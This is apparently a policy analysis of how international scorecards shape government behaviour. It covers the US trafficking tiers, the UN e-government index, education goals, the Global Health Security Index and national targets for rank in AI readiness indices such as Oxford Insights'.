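When the State Department started grading countries, fewer than 10 per cent of them had made human trafficking a crime. Roughly a decade later, about 70 per cent had. Many would have done so without the grades, because the United Nations adopted a protocol in 2000 that requires its parties to criminalise trafficking, and about 157 states had ratified it by autumn 2013. Kelley and Simmons tried to separate the effect of the grades from this wider movement.

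Kelley and Simmons's main advantage was that the State Department started grading countries at different times. It covered 79 countries in 2001 and nearly all of them by the end of the decade, so for several of those years they could compare graded countries with ungraded ones, which researchers studying Doing Business could not do. They followed about 160 countries from 2000 to 2011 and recorded when each fully criminalised trafficking. They counted a law only if it covered both sex and labour trafficking of men, women and children, and set minimum sentences of three to five years.

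Among countries that have not yet criminalised trafficking, their model estimates how much faster those in the report do so than those outside it. It accounts for civil liberties, the share of women in parliament, how many countries in the region have already acted, whether the country has ratified the protocol and how much data it publishes. Countries in the report criminalised trafficking at 3.6 to 3.9 times the rate of countries outside it. For example, if 5 per cent of the countries outside the report that still lacked a law passed one each year, 23 per cent would have one after five years. At 3.6 times that rate, 60 per cent would.

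The grade mattered as well as inclusion.

| Grade in the previous year | Rate of criminalising, compared with ungraded countries |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times (weak evidence) |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

Countries on the watch list acted more than two and a half times as fast as countries just above them in Tier 2. A country's first fall to the watch list or below had no clear effect a year later, but by the third year it had doubled the rate. That delay is plausible if a government has to draft a criminal statute and get it through parliament. The figure for Tier 1 is harder to explain by fear of embarrassment alone. Kelley and Simmons suggest that these governments wanted to keep their good grade. They may also just have been better at passing laws.

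Kelley and Simmons checked whether American diplomats gave bad grades to governments that were about to act anyway, and found no general pattern. The diplomats seem to have done so once, when they moved Jordan to the watch list to speed up a long-pending law. Badly graded countries tended to be more corrupt and less free, which should have made them slower to legislate, but they were also more likely to have ratified the protocol and to have active anti-trafficking groups, which should have made them faster. The main results held when the researchers left out the report's first four years, and again when they left out the European Union, which presses its own members to criminalise trafficking.

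The researchers used the trafficking reports as one of their sources on which countries had passed laws, so they could more easily have missed a law in a country that the reports didn't cover. This would exaggerate the effect of inclusion. The bias should matter much less for the comparison between Tier 2 and the watch list, since the Department reported on both groups. That comparison is the most persuasive part of the study, although the researchers could not see which Tier 2 countries had narrowly escaped the list. They do not say that their statistics prove causation. Even so, the study is better evidence that grading changes what governments do than anything available for Doing Business.

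US aid seems to have mattered less than the sanctions would suggest. It had little effect on its own, and being in the report was associated with faster criminalisation even in countries that received no aid. Countries that criminalised trafficking also did not get more aid afterwards.

### What officials did about a bad grade

Reputation might explain the response if aid doesn't. In *Scorecard Diplomacy* (2017), Kelley drew on thousands of diplomatic cables, some 90 interviews and a survey of non-governmental organisations to argue that public grades work by making officials worry about how their country looks. Pakistan's interior ministry, for instance, said the country's promotion from the watch list had "improved the stature of Pakistan before the world", and credited its minister. After Honduras received a Tier 2 grade, a newspaper there told the government to improve its policies because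 it had a legal and moral duty to, and because American cooperation was at stake.

Cables call for some caution, because a diplomat whose job is to press a government has a reason to report that the pressure is working, and a minister talking to an American ambassador has a reason to sound concerned. But governments also act in ways that suggest they care about the grade. Reuters reported in 2015 that many lobby US embassies to stay out of Tier 3. A Cambodian government website carries the U.S. Department of State's *2026 Trafficking in Persons Report Assessment Questions*, a questionnaire that the Department wrote for its own embassies.

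Cambodia cracked down on sex workers between receiving a bad grade and a better one. The State Department put the country in Tier 3 in 2005 and on the watch list in 2006 and 2007. In February 2008 a new Cambodian law came into force that criminalised trafficking for sex and labour. It also criminalised soliciting in public, whether or not anyone had been coerced. Police raided brothels and rounded up sex workers in parks and streets. The Department raised Cambodia to Tier 2 a few months after the law took effect, then put it back on the watch list in 2009.

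*Off the Streets* (2010), a Human Rights Watch investigation of the police campaign, documented beatings, rape and extortion by police and guards, and the unlawful detention of sex workers in government centres. It called on the government to suspend the parts of the law that made such abuse easier. For *Human Trafficking and Moral Panic in Cambodia* (2014), Keo and colleagues interviewed people in prison for trafficking. They concluded that a harsh law, enforced by a corrupt justice system, had led to the punishment of poor and powerless people, some of them on very weak evidence.

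The grades cannot explain all of this. Cambodia ratified the UN protocol in 2007 and so had to criminalise trafficking in any case, and US officials did not tell the police to beat anyone. But the American criteria gave the Cambodian government some reason to act against prostitution in general. One criterion is whether a government is trying to reduce demand for commercial sex, even when the people selling it are not victims. Congress first added this criterion in 2006, with effect from January 2008.

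### From laws to protection

Enforcement has grown more slowly worldwide than the laws whose spread Kelley and Simmons measured. The Department's totals show convictions rising from 4,166 in 2009 to 7,115 in 2023, and identified victims rising from 49,105 to 133,943. Some of the increase must come from better record-keeping, since most governments did not collect such figures systematically, or would not share them, before the Department started asking. The ILO and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021. That figure and the Department's do not cover quite the same thing, but governments still find only a tiny fraction of the people who need help.

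The grading rules also make law enforcement more visible than care for victims. If a government fails to supply figures on investigations, prosecutions, convictions and sentences after reasonable requests, the law normally requires the Department to presume that the government has not vigorously pursued traffickers. No such presumption applies to shelters or medical care. This gives an official with a small budget and a bad grade a reason to start with arrests.

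The Rio Times' coverage of the 2026 grades suggests that this sometimes happens. *Cabo Verde Moves Up to Tier 2 on Trafficking* (2026) reports that the country left the watch list after one new prosecution, with no conviction. *Djibouti Rises to Tier 2 in US Trafficking Report* (2026) attributes that country's rise to more convictions, although victims still lacked care. *Guyana Trafficking Probes Halve as US Keeps Tier 1* (2026) reports that Guyana kept its Tier 1 grade in a year when it referred only 25 of 390 victims to care and investigations fell from 31 to 16. Neither the arrests nor the care explains Guyana's grade. The Department weighs many other factors, so these cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

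Critics had predicted much of this. The American law professor Janie Chuang warned in *The United States as Global Sheriff* (2006) that the threat of sanctions would spread American priorities at the expense of the UN protocol. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry argued in *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016) that counting prosecutions and convictions makes trafficking look like a matter of catching criminals and draws attention away from the poverty and migration rules that leave people open to exploitation. On her account, the choice of what to count does harm even if no government tries to cheat.

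Defenders can answer that it is reasonable for a government to begin by passing a law, since prosecutors can't charge anyone without one. Anne Gallagher, an Australian lawyer who worked on the UN protocol, criticised the report's methods in *Improving the Effectiveness of the International Law of Human Trafficking* (2011), but she credited the threat of a bad grade with prompting real reforms. According to Reuters, American pressure helped get Switzerland to close loopholes that allowed the prostitution of minors, and got the Dominican Republic to convict more traffickers of children. Kelley and Simmons cite research suggesting that strict enforcement makes trafficking between two countries less likely.

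The Department also looks beyond the number of arrests. It requests information on the quality of victims' care, whether front-line officials follow the written procedures for referring victims to services, and whether any victims went to prison for what traffickers made them do. A government that rounds up sex workers to impress Washington could lose credit on that last point, but only if the Department finds out, and police are much more likely to report their arrests than their mistakes.

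The grades very probably sped up the spread of anti-trafficking laws, and in some countries they led to better protection. The evidence of harm is serious but consists of individual cases, and nobody has established how many raids or wrongful arrests the grades caused.

### Politics in the grades

In 2015 the State Department moved Malaysia up from Tier 3 to the watch list. That year Malaysian authorities had found dozens of suspected mass graves of migrants, and trafficking convictions had dropped from nine in 2013 to three in 2014. The United States was negotiating a trade agreement with Malaysia and other Pacific countries, and Congress had just barred the administration from using its new negotiating powers for deals with Tier 3 countries.

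Reuters interviewed more than a dozen sources in Washington and foreign capitals and reported that this was part of a pattern. The Department's trafficking experts had disagreed with its diplomats about the grades of 17 countries and lost 14 of the disputes, whereas in a typical year they won more than half. The experts had wanted to keep Malaysia and Cuba in Tier 3 and move China down to it, but the diplomats prevailed in all three cases. The Department denied that politics had played any part and said it decided grades only after rigorous analysis.

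The following year the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Human Trafficking* (2016) that the Department's 2015 and 2016 reports did not clearly justify some grades or changes of grade. GAO also recommended that the Department assess whether the report was effective, according to The Simons Center's *GAO recommends State improve TIP report*. The Department had been publishing the report for 15 years by then.

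Congress has since required the Department to base Tier 1 and Tier 2 placements on concrete actions and ignore promises about the following year. It also cut the maximum waiver of the automatic downgrade from two years to one. Senior diplomats can still overrule experts on whether a government's actions are significant.

Malaysia's promotion set an unhelpful example for governments that want a better grade. If a country can rise because Washington needs its cooperation on trade, helping Washington may be an easier way to move up than prosecuting employers who hold workers' passports. This weakens the incentive to protect people, even though the formal criteria have not changed.

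### The report in 2025 and 2026

The Department published the 2025 report nearly three months late, after laying off most of the staff in the office that prepares it, Lewis and Brunnstrom reported for Reuters. A deputy secretary of state told Congress that the office had lost 71 per cent of its staff that year, according to BusinessDay. Brazil and South Africa both fell to the watch list while their governments were in open dispute with the Trump administration. The timing does not prove that the grades were political, but with so few experts left, political motives are harder to rule out. In *TIP Report Release Reveals Serious Perils for America's Anti-trafficking Efforts* (2025), ATEST, a coalition of anti-trafficking groups, warned that the report's future was in danger.

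The U.S. Department of State released the 2026 edition on 8 October, more than three months after the legal deadline of 30 June, with a short statement, *Release of the 2026 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2026). In January the Department had said it might "further streamline" the report. A shorter report may include less of the country-by-country detail that lets outsiders check a grade against the facts.

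The United States has also graded itself since 2010 and kept itself in Tier 1 in 2025, according to PACT's *Inside the 2025 TIP Report* (2025). In August 2026, International Business Times UK's *Federal Sex Trafficking Prosecutions Plunge 22% As Trump's Crackdown Promises Stall* (2026) drew on a Reuters report to describe a sharp fall in federal cases, caused partly by staff shortages and diverted resources. Foreign officials can now cite that 22% fall when the United States urges them to prosecute vigorously.

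### How far the case applies to AI rankings

The trafficking grades suggest that AI rankings could encourage safeguards. Governments appear to respond to a score for protection, most strongly when they fall below a threshold that others recognise as shameful. Being graded does not in itself make a government hurry to deploy AI.

But governments tend to start with what outsiders can count, which for trafficking was a criminal law. Counting safeguards could also mislead. If a ranking gave points for each AI system a government had audited, an agency with five auditors could check 40 mail-sorting programs in the time it would need for one fraud model, and it would score far better. Families whose housing benefit depended on the fraud model would be no safer, and the ministry could cite the 40 audits when they complained.

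AI rankings also lack most of what makes the trafficking grades hard to ignore. No AI index has sanctions attached, though the results on aid suggest that this may matter less than it seems. The State Department also has embassies in most capitals, where diplomats can tell a minister which law is missing and ask about it again a few months later. Oxford Insights and Stanford have nothing comparable. And no government wants a reputation for tolerating slavery, whereas few voters would be ashamed to learn that their country scores badly on appeals against automated decisions. Kelley and Simmons ask whether grading works as well on subjects with less moral weight.

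Finally, the broad AI indices rank countries from first to last and have no equivalent of the watch list. A fall from 60th to 70th is disappointing, but it does not group a country with governments widely seen as having failed. An AI index that scored safeguards as the State Department scores trafficking laws would probably get a weaker response than the tiers do.

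## Scores for digital government, education and pandemic readiness

Three other international scorecards each resemble AI rankings in one respect. The United Nations (UN) ranks governments by how well they have adopted digital technology. Its Millennium Development Goals set a target for primary schooling but not for secondary enrolment, much as an AI index may count AI systems but not tests of them. The Global Health Security Index scored countries' readiness for epidemics a few months before COVID-19 began to spread, so researchers could compare the scores with what happened in the pandemic.

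### Online services and the people who use them

The UN's latest E-Government Survey, released on 19 November 2026, ranks all 193 member states and the State of Palestine on a single index. UN DESA's *E-Government Survey 2024* (2024) defines this index as the average of three others, which measure online services, telecommunications infrastructure and human capital. South Korea came first, ahead of Denmark, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026).

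News outlets reported good results within a day. Emirates 24|7's *UAE rises to fifth globally in E-Government Development Index* (2026) called the country's six-place rise a "new global milestone". Times of Oman's *Oman advances eight places to rank 33rd in UN e-Government Index 2026* (2026) celebrated Oman's eight-place rise.

Launching online services is a slow way to climb, because they make up only a third of the index. The world average rose from 0.6382 in 2024 to 0.6675 in 2026, on a scale from 0 to 1. A government whose other two scores had not changed would have needed this increase in its online-services score just to match the average gain:

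3 × (0.6675 − 0.6382) = 0.088

South Korea rose from fourth to first even though its online-services score was weaker, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea Leads 2026 U.N. E-Government Survey After 12-Year Gap* (2026). Still, a ministry can put a form online much faster than it can lay cables or educate adults, so an official who wants a quick gain will probably start with online services.

In 2007, the Irish academic Frank Bannister examined how much importance governments gave to e-government benchmarks and what pressure the benchmarks put on public managers. He warned that a badly designed benchmark could lead governments to chase points at the expense of what their own citizens needed. In the same year, *Benchmarking the e‐government bulldozer* (Salem, 2007) reviewed 44 reports comparing countries' e-government that had appeared since 2000.

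At a panel discussion reported by ITBusiness.ca, a speaker said that benchmarks "have considerable potency to beat you up" and complained about a benchmark question on booking hospital appointments online. Irish patients did not book their own hospital appointments, so the question made no sense in Ireland. A government could still have earned the point by building a booking page that no patient needed.

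Figures on use give this worry some support. The European Commission, which ran its own benchmark of online public services, wrote in its 2010 Digital Agenda that many services were available but few citizens used them. In 2009, 38 per cent of EU citizens had used the internet to deal with public services, compared with 72 per cent of businesses. But people may have had little reason to deal with the state that year, or may have preferred to do so in person. To blame the benchmarks, a researcher would have to show that services that earned points had fewer users than similar services that earned none. The evidence about governments' motives is mostly anecdotal.

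An online service that nobody uses wastes money but does little other harm. Claimants can't opt out of a fraud-detection model, so launching one for the sake of a rank could do much more damage. According to Xinhua, the UN's 2026 survey calls for officials to remain responsible for decisions made with AI, with human oversight and safeguards that auditors can check. A government climbs the ranking, however, by improving its online services, networks and human capital.

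### Primary and secondary schooling after 2000

The Millennium Development Goals offer a better test of whether governments neglect what nobody measures. In September 2000, UN members agreed to aims that included a full course of primary schooling for every child by 2015. The UN tracked primary enrolment and completion every year but set no target for secondary enrolment.

Bisbee, Hollyer and colleagues (2019), in *The Millennium Development Goals and Education*, tested whether governments had shifted effort from secondary to primary education to meet the target. They used enrolment figures for 114 countries from 1980 to 2010, leaving out countries with less than ten years of data and estimating the remaining gaps. For each country and year, they subtracted the enrolment rate in secondary and higher education from the rate in primary education. If governments had shifted effort, this difference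 should have grown after 2000 by more than each country's existing trend implied. They also allowed for foreign aid, economic growth, democracy and transparency, meaning how much economic data a government publishes.

In the simpler versions of the test, the difference was about 2 percentage points larger after 2000 than the researchers would otherwise have expected. The fullest version separates democracies from other states. At a transparency score of zero, the difference grew by 4.8 points in non-democracies and by 0.7 points in democracies.

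The raw figures look quite different. Enrolment rates can exceed 100 per cent because schools also enrol children outside the official age range.

| | Primary, before → after 2000 | Secondary and higher, before → after 2000 | Change in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 96.1% → 102.6% | 58.7% → 72.2% | 7.0 points smaller |
| Countries with income of up to $1,000 per person in 2000 | 80.7% → 95.5% | 31.7% → 43.4% | 3.2 points larger |

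Secondary and higher enrolment rose in both groups. Across all countries it rose by twice as many points as primary enrolment, which had little room left to grow. Bisbee and colleagues' finding is therefore about growth relative to earlier trends. They acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish a surge in primary enrolment from a decline at the higher levels. In a separate test, they found that primary enrolment grew faster after 2000 and that enrolment at the higher levels did not slow down. This makes it more likely that governments put extra effort into primary education, the level that counted, than that they took teachers away from secondary and higher education.

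A second statistical method also found primary and secondary education diverging. The method assumes that enrolment at the two levels moves together in the long run. The data clearly supported this assumption in only about half of the countries, but the results were similar when the researchers used only those countries.

The researchers do not claim to have shown that the goals caused the change. The goals applied to every country at once, as Doing Business did, and rich donor countries had adopted nearly identical goals in 1996. Clemens (2004) argued in *The Long Walk to School* that economic conditions and parents' education influence enrolment more than education policy does. Comparing two levels of schooling in the same country partly answers this objection, since a growing economy should help both.

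Research on individual schools shows substitution more directly. Bisbee and colleagues cite Sarah Fuller and Helen Ladd's study of American elementary schools, which the authorities judged by test results in the higher grades only. The schools moved better teachers from the lower grades to the higher ones.

Bisbee and colleagues expected a weaker effect in democracies because voters there already press governments for the services they want, and changing the mix of services is politically difficult. If the same is true of AI, governments are most likely to neglect unscored safeguards where citizens can do least about it. Those governments should also respond most to an index that credits safeguards.

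### Testing a readiness index against a pandemic

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (an American non-profit), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit released the Global Health Security Index in October 2019. They scored 195 countries on 34 indicators in six categories, such as detecting outbreaks, responding quickly and treating the sick. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100. The United Kingdom came second with 77.9 and ranked first for rapid response.

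By July 2020 the United Kingdom had recorded more COVID-19 deaths than any country except the United States and Brazil (Axios, *The U.K. was the most-prepared country for a pandemic*, 2020). Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues compared 36 OECD members on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to 15 May 2020 (*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, 2020). The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. New Zealand came first, although the index had ranked it 35th in the world. The correlation between the performance ranking and the index ranking was −0.41, so countries with better ranks on the index tended to do worse.

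Some of the data were poor, including recovery rates of an impossible 124 per cent for New Zealand and less than half of one per cent for the United Kingdom. But on deaths per million people alone, the United States ranked 29th and the United Kingdom 33rd. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) reported a similar failure for a larger group of countries, with a correlation of 0.31 between index scores and deaths per million.

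One of two weaknesses these early studies shared was their timing, because the virus reached some well-connected rich countries first. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major EU countries and the United Kingdom for longer. At first, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021.

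The other weakness was the death counts. Suppose two countries each lose 1,000 people per million to the virus, but one has good laboratories and records 900 of those deaths, while the other records 100. The better-prepared country then appears to have done nine times worse. Countries with high scores also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 killed far more old people than young ones.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They took each country's estimated excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) for 2020 and 2021, and divided them by the number of people who would have died if every age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. A result of 1 means a country did as badly as the United States would have done with the same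 age structure, and 2 means twice as badly.

The correlation between index scores and excess death rates was weakly positive (0.11) before the age adjustment and negative (−0.39) after it. Among countries with similar incomes, each extra 5 points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. A 20-point lead would therefore correspond to a ratio about 0.84 lower, which is a large difference relative to the world average of 1.79.

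*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) breaks the correction into steps. The table shows its results for the first 300 days after each country's first reported case.

| Death rate used | Difference for each extra 10 per cent on the index |
|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 3% higher |
| Corrected for unreported deaths | 7% lower |
| Corrected for unreported deaths and age | 10% lower |

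The first two differences could easily be chance, and the third is at the edge of statistical significance.

Better data therefore partly supported the index, but the result depends on which estimates of excess deaths researchers use. Many countries do not record all deaths, so modellers have to estimate the missing ones. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When they repeated the analysis with figures from the World Health Organization and The Economist, the relationship disappeared. They point out that those figures rely more heavily on reported COVID-19 deaths, which could bring back the original problem. Some of the researchers also worked for the index's makers, and one, Jennifer Nuzzo, had helped write the index. Even on the researchers' preferred figures, the United States came 41st out of 57 rich countries.

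*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the dispute over estimates by using only countries with complete monthly death records, 59 in all. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But the relationship weakened when the researchers analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, and in most years it was not statistically significant in either group. Smaller groups make any relationship harder to detect, but the result suggests that the index mainly distinguished rich countries from poorer ones. The same could be true of the AI readiness indices whose scores rise with income.

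The New Zealand health research centre PHCC reports that higher scores strongly predicted lower mortality in countries that are not islands, but had no meaningful relationship with mortality among islands. An island could keep the virus out by closing its borders, even if it had scored poorly on laboratories. The index seems to have been a rough guide to large differences between countries but a bad guide to the order of those at the top.

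### Treating a good score as permission

Politicians cared most about which countries ranked highest. On 26 February 2020, President Trump told reporters that the United States was "very, very ready" for the virus and cited its first place, according to the White House transcript. He also held up a chart of the best-rated countries, according to the copy kept by The American Presidency Project. PolitiFact confirmed the rank but added that the same study had found no country fully prepared. The average score worldwide was about 40 out of 100.

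Many people at home and abroad also believed that the United Kingdom was among the best-prepared countries in the world, Hallett (2024) found in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the country's public inquiry into the pandemic. Hallett concluded that it was in fact ill prepared. Officials had planned for influenza and had no system for testing, tracing and isolating people that they could expand quickly. Groupthink often undermined the advice that ministers received.

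The index can't have caused those failures, because it came out only weeks before the first cases and the government's pandemic strategy dated from 2011. At most it confirmed what officials already believed. Trump might also have said much the same without a chart. These cases show that leaders can use a readiness rank to reassure the public, but not that a rank made anyone less careful.

The reassurance was mistaken partly because safety depends on meeting a standard, and a rank only compares countries with one another. A country could rank first of 195 and still be unprepared. Similarly, a welfare ministry in the country ranked fifth for AI readiness would have to test its fraud model to find out how often it wrongly suspends a family's housing benefit, because the rank doesn't measure that.

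The American total also hid a weakness. In 2019 the country led four of the six categories but came 19th in risk environment, which includes how effective a government is and how much people trust it. In the study by Ledesma and colleagues, that category had the closest relationship with later deaths and was the only one linked to deaths in all three sets of estimates. A country with excellent engineers and computing power may likewise have nobody with the authority to stop a faulty AI system.

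Researchers could compare the health index scores with what happened in the pandemic. Nobody keeps an international count of the people whom government AI systems have wrongly refused benefits or flagged to the police, so an AI readiness index could predict outcomes less well than the health index without anyone finding out.

### When rankings have little effect

Some scorecards have very little effect. The "Skeptical Voices" part of *The Power of Global Performance Indicators*, edited by Kelley and Simmons, includes a chapter by Melissa Lee and Aila Matanock on the limits of indicators' influence on third-party policymakers, meaning officials elsewhere who might reward or punish a ranked state. If donors and trading partners largely ignore a score, a government loses one of its main reasons to improve it.

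Outsiders may also respond to a country's score without changing much there. Bisbee and colleagues found that aid for primary education rose after 2000, especially in countries where few children were in school. But aid explained at most a small part of the faster growth in primary enrolment, and even that result was statistically weak.

Their theoretical model helps explain when a target has no effect. A leader receives a reward for reaching it, such as praise or aid, but also has to keep supporters at home satisfied with a limited budget. There are three possible outcomes:

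- If the country already meets the target, the leader changes nothing.
- If the target is within reach, the leader moves just far enough to meet it.
- If reaching it would cost more than the reward is worth, or would cost the leader too much support, the leader ignores it.

Suppose an AI index gave a bonus to countries where at least half of all ministries use AI. The bonus would give a government at 60 per cent no reason to add another system. A government at 45 per cent might rush to launch a few before the next edition, while one at 5 per cent would probably not try. The risk of haste would therefore be greatest among countries just below the threshold. Without a threshold, every point can count, but a minister whose country ranks 150th may still see no achievable improvement worth announcing.

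Discover Society (2017) argues that indicators need interpretation before they can put an issue on the political agenda. A fall in an AI index can have several explanations, and officials can ignore the report unless a journalist, an opposition politician or a business group settles on one explanation and demands a response. In countries with good public information, voters may also learn little from a ranking.

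Finally, a government may find that it can't raise its score quickly. Clemens criticised education goals for assuming that the right policy and enough money could fill schools within a few years, although enrolment has historically taken much longer to rise. Half of the Oxford Insights score is just as slow to change, and a minister who discovers this may lose interest in the ranking.

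## How governments use AI rankings

In October 2024 Uzbekistan's president, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, made the country's place in an AI ranking an official target. His resolution *On the approval of the Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) commits the government to ensuring by 2030 that the country "ranks among the top 50 countries in the Government AI Readiness Index", which is produced by Oxford Insights. Uzbekistan was 87th at the time, and the strategy sets interim targets of 75th in 2026 and 65th in 2028.

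A presidential order that sets a target rank supports the third premise, that governments respond to AI rankings in particular. The support is stronger if officials have to act on the target.

### Uzbekistan's climb

The resolution gives several ministries responsibility for the rank. Its action plan also gives a research institute and a new AI centre under the digital ministry the task to "Improve the position of the Republic of Uzbekistan in international rankings and indices" on AI. They had to bring in international experts to analyse the country's position by May 2025 and send proposals to the cabinet by September. The digital minister is personally accountable for carrying out the whole resolution. The ministry also gets an interest-free loan of $50 million for AI development in general, not for raising the rank.

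The strategy sets targets for deploying AI alongside its rank target, which does not itself require deployment. The government wants AI-based services to make up 1 per cent of the services on its public services portal in 2026 and 10 per cent in 2030. It also wants 57 AI projects in the economy by 2026 and 185 by 2030. None of the strategy's target indicators covers errors, appeals or audits.

The deadlines show a similar order of priorities. Officials had until December 2024 to propose ways of adding AI to the government's online services, but until January 2026 to send the cabinet draft rules on AI ethics. The resolution does require the new centre to evaluate AI systems, but the centre is also meant to fund itself eventually, partly through contract projects and the sale of its shares in start-ups. It may therefore be reluctant to fail software made by a start-up it partly owns.

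Uzbekistan could reach 50th place without rushing to deploy new systems. With the index weights given earlier, its total in the 2025 edition is about 56.1, and Chile, in 50th place, has 59.3. The table shows three ways Uzbekistan could close the gap by improving on a single pillar.

| Pillar | Uzbekistan's score | Score needed | Country near that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 47.1 | 59.8 | Denmark (59.5) |
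| Public-sector adoption | 64.4 | 85.7 | Denmark (85.3) |
| Resilience | 38.0 | 70.0 | Kenya (70.7) |

Uzbekistan could get there through public-sector adoption alone only by outscoring Denmark, one of the world's most advanced digital governments, on that pillar. Improving resilience looks more achievable, since Kenya has the necessary resilience score and ranks six places below Uzbekistan overall. A government would probably work on several pillars at once, but an adviser who studied the index carefully would have little reason to recommend rushing to launch AI systems.

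Mirziyoyev sped up AI deployment. *The implementation of artificial intelligence technologies to be elevated* (2025), on the President of Uzbekistan's website, describes a meeting he chaired on 21 October 2025, a month after the proposals on rankings were due. The government had already carried out more than 30 pilot projects, some in public services and public safety, and now planned 100 more. Cities and districts would get AI advisers, and from 2026 the government would rate ministries and regions on how they implemented AI. The timing suggests that the work on rankings may have influenced these plans, but the official account mentions the index only as proof of success.

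That account credits the strategy and the new centre with a rise of 17 places within a year. UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Aims to Enter the Top 50 Countries in Artificial Intelligence* gives the new rank as 70th. The rise must have been in the 2024 edition, because the 2025 edition came out only in December. The centre can hardly have caused it, since the action plan gave officials until March 2025 just to send the cabinet a draft founding document. The strategy could have earned points as soon as Mirziyoyev approved it.

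By August 2026 Uzbekistan ranked 62nd, already ahead of its 2028 target, according to its president's *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026). Officials still called for more than 100 AI projects that year, compared with 57 in the original plan, which suggests that the ranking was not the main reason for haste. By then they had a stronger economic motive. UzDaily reports that the strategy expected AI services to bring in $1.5 billion by 2030, but that foreign experts had since put the country's potential at $10 billion.

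Uzbekistan's domestic rating probably puts more pressure on officials than the international Oxford Insights index. A district governor's AI adviser can do almost nothing about the country's place in the index, but can persuade a local office to start using a system. The government had chosen 222 such advisers by August 2026 and wanted to judge them by performance indicators. Modi similarly ranked India's states on business reforms. The international index encourages haste only weakly, but the domestic rating could still encourage it if it counts projects and ignores safeguards.

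### Targets in Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine

Türkiye set an earlier, less precise rank target. The Government of Turkey's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021-2025* (2021) lists seven headline goals for 2025, one of which is to ensure that "Turkey ranks among the top 20 countries in international AI indices". Others include employing 1,000 people in AI in central and local government and contributing to international standards for responsible AI. The drafters evidently consulted rankings, since their nine references include AI publications from Oxford Insights, Stanford and Tortoise Media.

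The clause doesn't name an index, so officials could choose one. Vice President Yılmaz said Turkey had risen from 44th in global AI indices in 2021 to 34th by the end of 2024, Daily Sabah reported. Oxford Insights ranked it 53rd in 2025. President Erdoğan then presented a plan for 2026 to 2030 without saying whether the government had met the old strategy's main goals, according to Turkish Minute's *Erdoğan sets new AI goals as previous strategy commitments remain unfulfilled*. The new plan reserves at least 2 per cent of public investment programmes for AI and makes public institutions the first buyers of successful Turkish AI products. It also promises rules based on the risk of each application. The commitment to buy Turkish products looks more like support for domestic industry than a response to a missed rank.

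Saudi Arabia's best-known target, to be among the top 15 nations in AI by 2030, does not appear in the published text of its strategy. Sharma reported the target in *Saudi Arabia unveils national strategy for data and AI* when the kingdom launched the strategy. Levy Yeyati quotes it as an example of a government pursuing a rank, though he dates the strategy to 2024. The *National Strategy for Data & AI*, which the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) published in October 2020, sets no target for overall rank. Its targets for 2030 include "Top 10 countries in Open data index" and a place in the top 20 for peer-reviewed publications on data and AI. A government can reach both by publishing data and paying for research, without deploying AI. Officials may still have announced the top-15 target separately.

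Ukraine's target is the closest to what critics describe. In *+14 spots in a year* (2025), a statement about the Oxford Insights index, the Ministry of Digital Transformation says it wants Ukraine to be one of the world's top three countries for public-sector use of AI. Officials could pursue that aim simply by deploying more systems. The statement includes no deadline and no index for measuring progress.

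| Country | Target | Tied to deployment or governance? | Who is responsible | Rank in the corrected 2025 Oxford Insights index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uzbekistan | Top 50 in the Oxford Insights index by 2030 | Neither, but deployment targets stand beside it | Named ministries; a centre and an institute propose improvements | 62nd |
| Türkiye | Top 20 in AI indices by 2025 | Neither | The clause names nobody | 53rd |
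| Saudi Arabia | Top 15 in AI by 2030 (press report) | Neither | SDAIA leads the strategy | 15th |
| Saudi Arabia | Top 10 for open data and top 20 for publications by 2030 | Neither; data and research | SDAIA leads the strategy | Not measured separately |
| Ukraine | Top three for public-sector AI adoption | Deployment | The digital ministry announced it | 27th for public-sector adoption |

These four countries show that some governments want a high rank enough to say so officially. Of the four, only Uzbekistan's documents also show that officials were ordered to improve the country's rank. Four countries are too few to show how common rank targets are, since SDAIA counted about 50 governments that had an AI strategy or were writing one by 2020, and many more have written one since.

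### Taking credit in December 2025

Most official statements about AI rankings are publicity. After Oxford Insights released its 2025 index, Egypt's communications ministry announced that the country had risen 14 places to 51st, according to Egypt Today's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025*. Ukraine's ministry announced that its country had also risen 14 places, to 40th. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* reported that Kazakhstan had risen 16 places to 60th and now led Central Asia, a position Uzbekistan had claimed two months earlier.

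All three announcements compared ranks calculated with different methods, because Oxford Insights had just revised its index. Egypt's ministry also compared the country's score of 57.5 points with its 55.6 the year before. A change of method may therefore explain part of each rise, as it may explain part of Switzerland's fall in the IMD ranking. Egypt's minister, Amr Talaat, attributed the progress to the country's own efforts.

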